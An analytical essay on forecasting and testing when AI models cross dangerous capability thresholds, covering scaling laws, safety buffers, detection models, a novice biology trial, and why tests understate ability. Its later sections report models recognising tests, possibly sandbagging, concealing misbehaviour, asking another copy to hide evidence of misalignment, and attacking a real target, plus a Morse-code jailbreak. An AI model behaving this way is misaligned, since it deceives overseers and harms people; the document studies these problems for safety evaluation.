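Smooth improvement can produce a crossing that looks sudden. Suppose a cyberattack takes twenty steps and fails if any step fails. If the model completes each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*²⁰. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula for answers in which every token has to be right.

The attack succeeds about 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, about 36% at 95%, and about 82% at 99%. A chart of per-step reliability would show modest gains even as the model went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at the full attack.

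Developers can also easily miss the early part of the curve. A model that completes each step 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time, and a developer that ran thirty attempts would have roughly a 70% chance of seeing no success. It might conclude that the model lacks the ability, even though the model already completes most steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues would be right to attribute this jump to all-or-nothing scoring, but that scoring suits this case because the damage to the attacked network depends on whether the whole attack works. Their result is more useful as advice on what to measure. A developer that tests the steps separately can track improvements in reliability and estimate when a model will be able to complete the whole task.

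On real tasks, a model that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than the formula predicts. If no model can do one of the steps, the success rate stays at zero however good models get at the other nineteen, and the ability really does arrive suddenly once a model learns that step.

### Luck in training

Part of the unpredictability comes from chance. Training starts from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of different random starts. Among models of the same size, some learned a method that also worked on longer numbers than they had trained on, while others almost completely failed to. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size would have seen a sudden jump at a size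 determined by chance. Switching to a continuous metric didn't remove the split between successes and failures.

They found a similar split in a small language model from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset part of the model to random values, retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different random starts. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models learned to answer in the required format, while the other group never did and so kept scoring near zero. A model three times as large learned the format consistently.

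A frontier developer can't afford eighty full-size runs, so it gets one outcome without seeing the distribution that repeated runs would produce. Zhao and colleagues worked with small models and simple skills, and chance may matter little for skills that a frontier model learns easily. Chance is more worrying for skills at the edge of what a model can do, which is where a capability threshold usually lies while developers are still debating it.

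Chance also affects when a skill appears within a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that skills appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task, known as its attention patterns. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used one such pattern as a warning sign. In 30 small models with identical settings, the time at which the pattern formed almost perfectly predicted when a later skill would appear, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. However, in an artificial language that rewarded the pattern for a different reason, the simple version of the test gave a false warning in all ten runs in which the skill could not develop. A stricter rule avoided these errors. The paper is a single-author preprint about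 small models, and its method depends on knowing the precursor, which a skill as broad as planning a cyberattack may not have.

### Predicting test scores from smaller models

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from whether emergence is real to how well a developer can predict particular scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Trends on the same test could also differ between research groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an erratic one in another's.

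Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results by controlling the conditions (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). They trained 130 models and, for their main forecasts, kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed. They fitted the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy on a test, *C* is the computation used in training, and *A* and α are constants for that test. On twelve popular benchmarks, the formula predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error of about two percentage points.

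This is impressive, but the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The researchers also used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. A developer still some way from a threshold may have no such runs if all its models so far have failed the test.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to extract information from models that fail. They made each problem easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Scores rose smoothly as the help increased, and extra help had much the same effect as extra size. The researchers could therefore fit one curve to size and help together, then use it to predict how a larger model would do with no help at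 all.

Across several families of models and three hard benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary scaling law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three points. The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on chance. In one set that used a stronger model as the helper, the mean error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several random starts for most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one.

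Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests, and applying it there would be awkward because it relies on problems with worked solutions. For a known biological threat, someone would have to write out the dangerous procedure and keep it secure, while for a novel weapon nobody would have a solution to write out. It is also unclear how well the results would apply to a frontier developer's own models, since only one of the five model families they used was designed as a series for studying scale.

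Post-training adds further uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models pretrained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in capability after post-training. A forecast made before pretraining therefore has to allow for reinforcement learning methods that the developer may not have invented yet.

Forecasts get easier once a run has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who include all three sceptics from the 2025 study, gave up on finding one formula for every test. They trained a neural network on the public records of many open models to extrapolate a model's scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

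For a finished model, developers can also forecast behaviour too rare to show up in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, 2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to draw out a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. It then extrapolated from the ten most effective prompts to a much larger number of attempts. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that real users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers. It also needs a finished model to test, so it can inform a decision about release but not about whether to train the model.

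### Early warning evaluations

An early warning evaluation is a test that a model should start to pass some time before it reaches a threshold. In the twenty-step example, a developer might be concerned about a model that completes half of its attacks, which requires about 96.6% reliability per step. It could set the early warning at 90% per step, when the model still fails seven attacks in eight.

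According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, research and safety staff at the Forum's member companies look for signs of a large advance before a training run, such as more computation, a better algorithm or a new kind of input. Some companies exempt runs below a certain amount of computation, unless the model is specialised in a risky field, for example by training mostly on biological sequences. If the staff expect a big jump, they may work through possible threats in advance and recommend changes to the training data or closer monitoring.

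During a training run, automated benchmarks and measures of loss on scientific text can show that a model is departing from the pattern of earlier models. Some developers are also trying tests of graded difficulty and partial credit for unfinished tasks, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests. A surprisingly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

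The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes that developers cannot yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark will translate into real-world ability, and that the science of capability prediction "remains nascent". Early warnings are most useful for prompting a developer to examine a model more closely. Automated tests take days, but a closer examination of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. A warning in the last days of a training run may therefore not leave time for one before staff want to start using the model.

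### How large a safety buffer has to be

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The margin's size depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer goes between tests.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete on their own has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that tests one model and then its successor six months later should expect 1.5 doublings in between, so the successor may handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If the developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, it has to act once a model reaches about 14 hours, because the successor could exceed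 40 hours by the next test.

The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. Anthropic notes that the doubling time used to be seven months. A developer still relying on that figure would expect 1.8-fold growth in six months and would set its alarm at 22 hours. If progress had sped up to a doubling every four months, the successor to a model just under the alarm could handle 62-hour tasks, well past the danger level, even though no test had triggered the alarm.

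A buffer of 2.8 is a minimum because it covers only average progress between tests. Users may find better prompts and tools after a release, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave room for this or to treat test results as valid for a limited time. If better tools could let the model complete tasks that are 50% longer, the buffer would have to grow to about 4.2 and the alarm would drop to between nine and ten hours. The developer would need an even larger buffer to allow for test errors and for a model that improves faster than the trend.

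A developer can shrink the buffer by testing more often. With monthly tests, expected growth between tests is only a factor of about 1.2. This works during a training run, when there are intermediate versions to test, but it doesn't help with the decision to begin pretraining, which requires a forecast that extends to the finished model.

A large buffer also means that some models will get strong safeguards they don't need. With a buffer of 2.8, the developer applies those safeguards to models with about a third of the ability it considers dangerous. This explains why companies hesitate to commit to a number, though I don't think it justifies a small buffer.

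Anthropic's early sixfold buffer was set in units of scaling rather than capability. Without a reliable law relating computation to the capability in question, nobody can tell whether scaling a model sixfold will make it a slightly better assistant or give it the step it was missing for a dangerous task.

### How well forecasts have done

Most of the accurate results above come from tests in hindsight. The researchers hid the scores of large models that already existed and checked whether they could predict them from the scores of small models. This is a fair test of a formula, but it is easier than committing to a forecast before anyone has trained the large model.

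The best-known forecasting success at a frontier company is OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Average performance followed the predicted trend, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

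There have also been errors in the other direction. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the type of model or its training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues describe how Google got above chance by training PaLM, a model of the same broad type, with about eight times as much computation. PaLM's result came within two years of GPT-3's and showed that this kind of model could learn the skill.

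The trend in task length is a more recent warning. Someone who extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time would have expected the length to grow about 3.3-fold in a year, whereas doubling every four months gives eightfold growth.

Forecasts of threshold crossings are harder to score. Anthropic's early work on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 relied on a useful forecast, but nobody can call that forecast correct without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company publish evidence that could serve as more of a leading indicator of AI progress. It also criticised the report's argument for overlooking a substantial acceleration of research before full automation, when a warning would be useful.

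### Thresholds a developer can see coming

A developer has the best chance of anticipating a threshold crossing when the dangerous task breaks down into known steps and current models already manage some of them. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity met both conditions. GPT-5.2-Codex had only narrowly missed it, so a forecaster could tell without a scaling law that the next model might cross it.

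It is harder to forecast when a model will be able to help novices with known biological threats. Developers can track rising scores on biology benchmarks over several model generations, but a novice's success in a laboratory also depends on manual skill, materials and patience, which scaling laws don't predict. For automated AI research, developers can extrapolate from existing trends, and Anthropic declared its own threshold met partly because of models it expected to build. However, the change in the task-length trend suggests that such forecasts are better at identifying a likely period than a date.

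Novel weapons and new kinds of cyberattack are much harder to forecast, because success may depend on a step that every current model fails, and there may be no worked solution to build hints from. Dangers for which nobody has written a threshold are the hardest to forecast. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

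A forecast is more useful for deciding when to prepare than for ruling out the need to prepare. If the next model could plausibly reach a threshold, the developer has good reason to finish the safeguards before pretraining starts. If the forecast is that the model won't reach the threshold, the developer still has to test it during training, because the forecast may rest on a trend that has since sped up or on small models that failed only because they couldn't do one step of a task.

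## What a capability test can prove about a threshold

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of relying on forecasts. But most capability thresholds describe things that nobody can test directly. For example, a company can't give a novice a model and see whether they build a biological weapon. Instead, it tests something safer that it can score, then uses the score to argue whether the model has reached the threshold.

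### From a threat scenario to a verdict

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six member companies and finds that they differ only slightly. Each depends on whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

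To assess whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, with what skills and money, and what currently stops them. It then chooses a proxy task, which is safer but needs much the same skill. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, lists tests on laboratory protocols, on troubleshooting in virology and on predicting how well the shell of a virus will package its contents. The developer scores the model on the task and compares the score with a cut-off, often the performance of human experts. Finally, someone judges what all the results together imply about the threshold.

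An error can enter at any of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a test of whether a model can think up novel biological threats. A model that fails it might still help an attacker in an untested way. An attacker could also combine a model that has good ideas with one that can carry them out, even if each fails when tested alone. The expert cut-off depends on the assumption that a novice with a model becomes dangerous only when the pair approaches expert level.

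The final judgement is hard to check because the thresholds contain words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which the companies have not defined. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises this vagueness and the treatment of thresholds as yes-or-no lines with no probabilities attached. A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. The AI developer Magic set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a doubling of productivity on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure.

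Developers need fewer assumptions to interpret a test that is closer to the real threat, but such tests take more resources. The least demanding approach compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability that, according to experts, attackers currently lack and cannot succeed without. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a large part of the attack in a safe form. Even a simulation differs from a real attack, which developers cannot carry out for legal and safety reasons. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would settle whether a model has crossed the biological threshold.

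### What success and failure show

Astra's working attack on a hardened browser showed that the model could build one. Better prompts or a longer test could only have added to that finding. If Astra had failed, OpenAI could not have concluded from the failure alone that it lacked the ability. The model might have needed a better tool, more attempts or a clearer instruction, or it might have deliberately shown less than it could do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states this asymmetry formally: tests of behaviour set a lower limit on a model's capability, but they set an upper limit only if the model cooperates.

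Rare behaviour is hard to detect even when a model is cooperative. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any budget of attempts and standard of evidence, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result provides no useful evidence, however varied the prompts. The paper proposes more sensitive scoring as a remedy. A judge that also counts borderline answers will see more events, so a rate that was too low to detect may become detectable.

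Testers sometimes miss an ability because they ask for it in the wrong way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

Passing a test proves only that the model can do the task tested, so GPT-5.3-Codex could pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests without proving that it had reached the High threshold. To prove that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs a task so hard that any model able to do it must be over the threshold. Ruling out a crossing requires an easier task that is a necessary step in every route to the harm, and the model must be unable to do it even with good prompts and tools.

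If a model fails at an easy step that the dangerous capability requires, that is quite strong evidence that the model is below the threshold, so a developer can clear a weak model quickly. Once a model can do all the easy steps, the developer loses this evidence but doesn't yet have evidence that the model is above the threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test catches 80% of models that have crossed and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that have not. For 1,000 such models, the results would be as follows.

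| | Alarm | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not crossed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The test clears 760 models, 40 of which have crossed the threshold. A cleared model therefore has a 5.3% chance of having crossed, down from 20% before the test, but a developer that cleared twenty such models would still expect about one of them to be over the threshold. An alarm is also inconclusive, because only 160 of the 240 models that set it off, or two in three, have crossed.

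The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the developer had started at 50%, perhaps because the previous model had only just fallen short, the same clear result would leave an 18% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If it had started at 5%, the remaining chance would be about 1%. Two developers who get the same result on the same test can therefore reasonably disagree about what it means.

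To lower the chance of a crossing from 20% to 1% with one clear result, the developer would need a test that catches about 96% of crossings. It could instead run a second test of the same quality. Two clear results would lower the chance to about 1.2% if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both tests would miss the same crossings, because they use the same weak prompts or overlook the same route to harm, the second result adds nothing and the chance stays at 5.3%. Two sets of multiple-choice biology questions are likely to share more errors than a set of questions and a laboratory trial.

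A larger problem is that nobody knows the real figures. Doctors can measure how often a test misses a disease because they eventually find out who had it. Developers have few models that everyone agrees have crossed a threshold, and none for novel biological weapons, so in practice the 80% in the example would be an estimate.

Jackson and colleagues propose making such estimates openly, with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked variables, such as the quality of a model's attack code and the skill of the attacker, with probabilities for how each affects the next. New test results update all the connected probabilities. Where data are missing, experts supply an estimate, which is weighted as if it came from a certain number of observations, depending on how confident they are. This would make it easier to see where two people disagree, but it wouldn't improve their guesses, and an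 exact-looking output could hide how much of it was guesswork.

### When every model gets the same result

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose 98% of models over the threshold set off an alarm, but so do 95% of those below it. In the worked example, an alarm would then raise the chance that a model has crossed the threshold from 20% to only 20.5%. A test that nearly every model fails has the same problem. If 3% of models over the threshold and 1% of those below it succeed, a failure lowers the chance from 20% to 19.7%.

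A test can also lose its value for a threshold decision long before models reach a perfect score. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored an average of 22% on portions of it, while recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The test can still rank these models, but if the developer's cut-off is expert performance, they all exceed it, and better models will too. Novices working with a model scored only 28%, so the model's own score was also a poor guide to how much it helped the people the threshold is about.

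Developers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, as OpenAI did when Astra scored 100% on a public set of software attacks. Harder tests are still possible in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. A low score might therefore reassure a developer about a novice working alone, but not about someone who knows enough to supply the hint.

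A harder test also needs a new cut-off. Nobody has established what LabBench score would indicate that a model is dangerous, and its tasks come from ordinary drug discovery and genomics. The harder test distinguishes between models, but the developer has to work out again how the scores relate to the threat.

### A mathematical model of late detection

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model what happens when AI systems keep improving and the tests have gaps. They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can rank their tests along it. At each level, the tests have a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect danger of that level. The tests never detect more danger than the AI system poses, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detected danger, so it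 is a lower limit on the true danger.

Let *y* be the model's true level, *y\** the threshold and *k* the sensitivity, which for now is the same everywhere. The chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

*P*(missed) = *e*^(−*k*(*y* − *y\**)).

When the model has only just reached the threshold (*y* = *y\**), the chance of a miss is 100%, because under the assumptions only success at a task beyond the threshold reveals the crossing, and the model can't yet do any of those tasks. With a sensitivity *k* of 0.5, the chance of a miss is still 61% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 37% at two units. The estimate of danger settles at about 1/*k* behind the true level, which is two units here.

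In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models advance by one unit per time step. At a sensitivity of 2, evaluators detect the crossing half a step late on average. At 0.5, they detect it about 1.5 steps late and have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it on this scale.

Bova and colleagues then let the tests' sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 40% for the weaker set of tests, but only to about 10% for the stronger set, which has a good chance of detecting it between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies beyond the level where sensitivity falls, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Excellent tests for existing models therefore do little to protect a developer whose threshold is far above those models'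 capabilities.

Evaluators who build tests only for the threshold can't see models approaching it, and they may take the lack of results as a sign that danger is far off. If they test only near the current frontier, they choose each new test using an estimate that is already too low, and the errors accumulate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also recommend starting early, because evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. They warn that competition may cut spending on new tests. Earlier investment would keep the estimates looking accurate for a while, but they would then suddenly fall far behind.

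The model gives another reason for a safety buffer. A developer whose estimates are two units below the true level could set its alarm two units below the level it considers dangerous, but it would have to know how sensitive its tests are. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from them. They also acknowledge that real tests produce false alarms and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their numbers are best read as illustrations of how gaps in testing delay detection. They modelled only a lower limit on danger and left the upper limit to later work, so their results help explain why developers notice crossings late, but not how a developer could rule one out.

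### The trial with 153 novices

A developer that distrusts proxies can observe novices working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

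The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without them, or 6.6%. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the other group did, although chance could plausibly explain the difference. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made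 success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made participants somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

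One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier with precautionary safeguards. The trial is therefore the closest thing to a check on that decision, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold, which concerned models that "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background. If a doubling counts as significant, the results are compatible with Opus 4 being above or below the threshold. If only a tenfold increase counts, they are good evidence that it was below.

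The trial's conditions also differed from those in the threshold. Anthropic's definition gave attackers up to a year and compared the model with the online resources of 2023. The trial gave participants about 156 hours, and its comparison group used the internet of 2025 with AI tools blocked. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. More time might have made the models more useful, but having to set up a laboratory would stop many attackers even with a model's help.

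Models with impressive benchmark scores did not help more novices finish, and people who think the biological risk is exaggerated can fairly cite that result. It is evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, at least for people with four hours of training in how to use them. It is much weaker evidence about better-trained users, and weaker still about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. The models of 2026 gave more accurate advice, which might remove some of these difficulties, but accurate advice doesn't guarantee success at the bench, and only another trial could show how much difference it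 makes.

Results from another trial would also arrive late. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication on 18 February 2026, and a company that releases eight models a year would release about five in that time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically and applying their results to representative models, since they cost too much to repeat for each release. That is probably the best available use of them, but the developer then has to use cheaper tests to argue that the trial's results apply to the model it wants to release.

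### Why developers say they cannot rule out a crossing

The Hindustan Times reports that Google joined Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 in strengthening its biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its models would help novices. All three companies' models had become too good for the easy tests, and nobody had run a realistic test large enough to settle the question. The same wording has since been used for other models and fields. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in the safety summary for its new model, cannot rule out various thresholds. The Singapore Consensus says more broadly that current tests in general are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

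Taken literally, that would apply to almost any model, including weak ones that nobody worries about. In practice, developers accept less than certainty. If a model is far below a threshold, even a large test error would not change the result. Near the threshold, a small error could change it, so developers need stronger evidence there, where it is hardest to get. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's framework that deals with this in stages. If preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities", the company must study the capability in more depth.

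A serious weakness of the phrase is that it doesn't indicate how likely a crossing is. In the worked example, a cautious developer could use it both after a clear result, when the chance of a crossing is about 5%, and after an alarm, when it is about 67%. That difference matters greatly when deciding how much protection a model needs. Nobody has measured how often developers' tests miss a crossing, so developers have a legitimate reason to avoid an exact figure, but they could still give a rough range.

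## Why tests can understate what a model can do

A model can score below its real ability because the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or because it recognised the test and held back. It can also cheat, which leaves the testers with results they don't know how to score. Developers need to find out which has happened, since better tools will raise the score of a model that lacked them but may not raise the score of one that is holding back.

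### Weak elicitation

A model's performance depends on the set-up around it. The same model might answer a question in one attempt, or work for hours with a search engine, a programming environment and software that checks each result. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with the best prompts, tools, computation and further training.

Extra computation at run time can make a model much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who makes fifty has a chance above 99%. The attacker also has to recognise the success, which is usually easy in hacking because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. In biology, a wrong procedure can look as convincing as a right one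 until someone has spent weeks testing it in the laboratory, so extra attempts help less.

If nobody can check the answers, a user can ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. With two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts would be right about 98% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if the model is right only 40% of the time, because the majority would then be right only about 2% of the time. In practice, a model repeats many of the same mistakes across attempts, so voting usually changes accuracy less than this.

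Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it plausible that the model could still reliably complete many software tasks of an hour or more in a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR had not measured this. It did not think the possibility changed the verdict, because the set-up would be impractical and an hour's work is probably far too little for serious sabotage.

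Anthropic had also cited how easy Opus 4 was to jailbreak as a sign that its capabilities were limited. METR saw barely any connection between the two, which seems right, since a model that is easy to jailbreak may still be very good at complex work.

A refusal can also look like an inability. Testers measuring capability therefore ask for a version of the model with its safety restraints removed. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final one. The difference matters most when filters block a dangerous ability but someone might defeat them, or steal the model to avoid them.

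A verdict on one version of a model becomes less reliable as set-ups improve. A developer can slow this by stating in advance which changes would void the verdict. METR did something similar when it extended its finding about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). A powerful new tool would count as a change under that rule even if the weights stayed the same.

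### Models that notice the test

Tests often differ from ordinary use in ways that a capable model can detect. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This directly undermines tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass them and still behave badly in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness doesn't lower capability scores by itself, but it makes it possible for a model to hide its abilities specifically during tests.

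In an experimental training run at OpenAI, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that rarely recognises tests at the start of a run could therefore recognise them much more often by the end. Other findings also suggest that models may recognise tests, but they are less exact. In 2025, METR thought Anthropic overstated how confidently it could rule out an effect of evaluation awareness on its assessment of Opus 4. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment.

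Researchers who count only the cases in which a model mentions a test in its written reasoning get a lower limit on how often it recognises one. METR objected, in the case of Opus 4, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to recognise a test without writing anything down. Anthropic conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

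A model's statements about its situation can also mislead in the other direction. During one of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and judged that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. A count of statements about tests would have recorded this as evaluation awareness, even though the model was attacking a real target.

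The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, which Anthropic is working on. Developers also need a way to tell whether the tests are realistic enough. METR suggests checking whether a model can distinguish a test from real use, preferably after fine-tuning it (training it further) to do this well. If the fine-tuned version still can't tell them apart, the original probably can't either. If it can, there are clues that distinguish the two, but the original model may not have used them.

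### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can. A person could instruct it to do this, or it could do it on its own. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model might hide an ability so that it is more likely to be deployed or is monitored less.

Anthropic's 2025 report gave a reason to doubt that Opus 4 would hide its abilities. Opus 4's unreliability limited how widely the company used it and how much it let the model do, so a model looking for chances to commit sabotage would have done better to show more ability. METR disagreed, because a model might gain by keeping a high capability undetected, or by misleading researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity. Capability thresholds strengthen METR's argument. A model that looks more capable usually gets more work, but it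 can also be confined more tightly if it is judged to have crossed a threshold.

There is little evidence that frontier models deliberately underperform outside experiments. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). The same review caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some misconduct.

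The evidence that models deliberately hide their capabilities is indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. A model that hides its actions might also hide its capabilities, but none of these incidents was a confirmed case of hidden capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says that a milder form of sandbagging clearly exists, in which a model puts in less effort because it lacks motivation. He expects testers to catch conscious sandbagging over time but is less sure that they would catch this milder form. He doubts that the effect is large enough yet to be a serious problem.

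One way to check whether a model is withholding an ability is to fine-tune it on tasks like those in the test and reward success, which pushes it to use the ability if it has it. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2025, saying that it had worked hard to improve Opus 4's performance and that the model would find it very difficult to underperform deliberately against such training. METR replied that the report gave too little detail about the training. If Anthropic had trained the model mainly on short tasks, the training would do little to stop it from holding back on long ones. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how closely the training matches the ability in question. For biological weapons the match will probably be poor, since developers have good reasons not to train a model to make them.

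METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about a model's performance before testing it. If the model then scored lower than predicted, the developer would know which results to investigate. A low score would not prove that the model held back, because forecasts of particular scores are often wrong.

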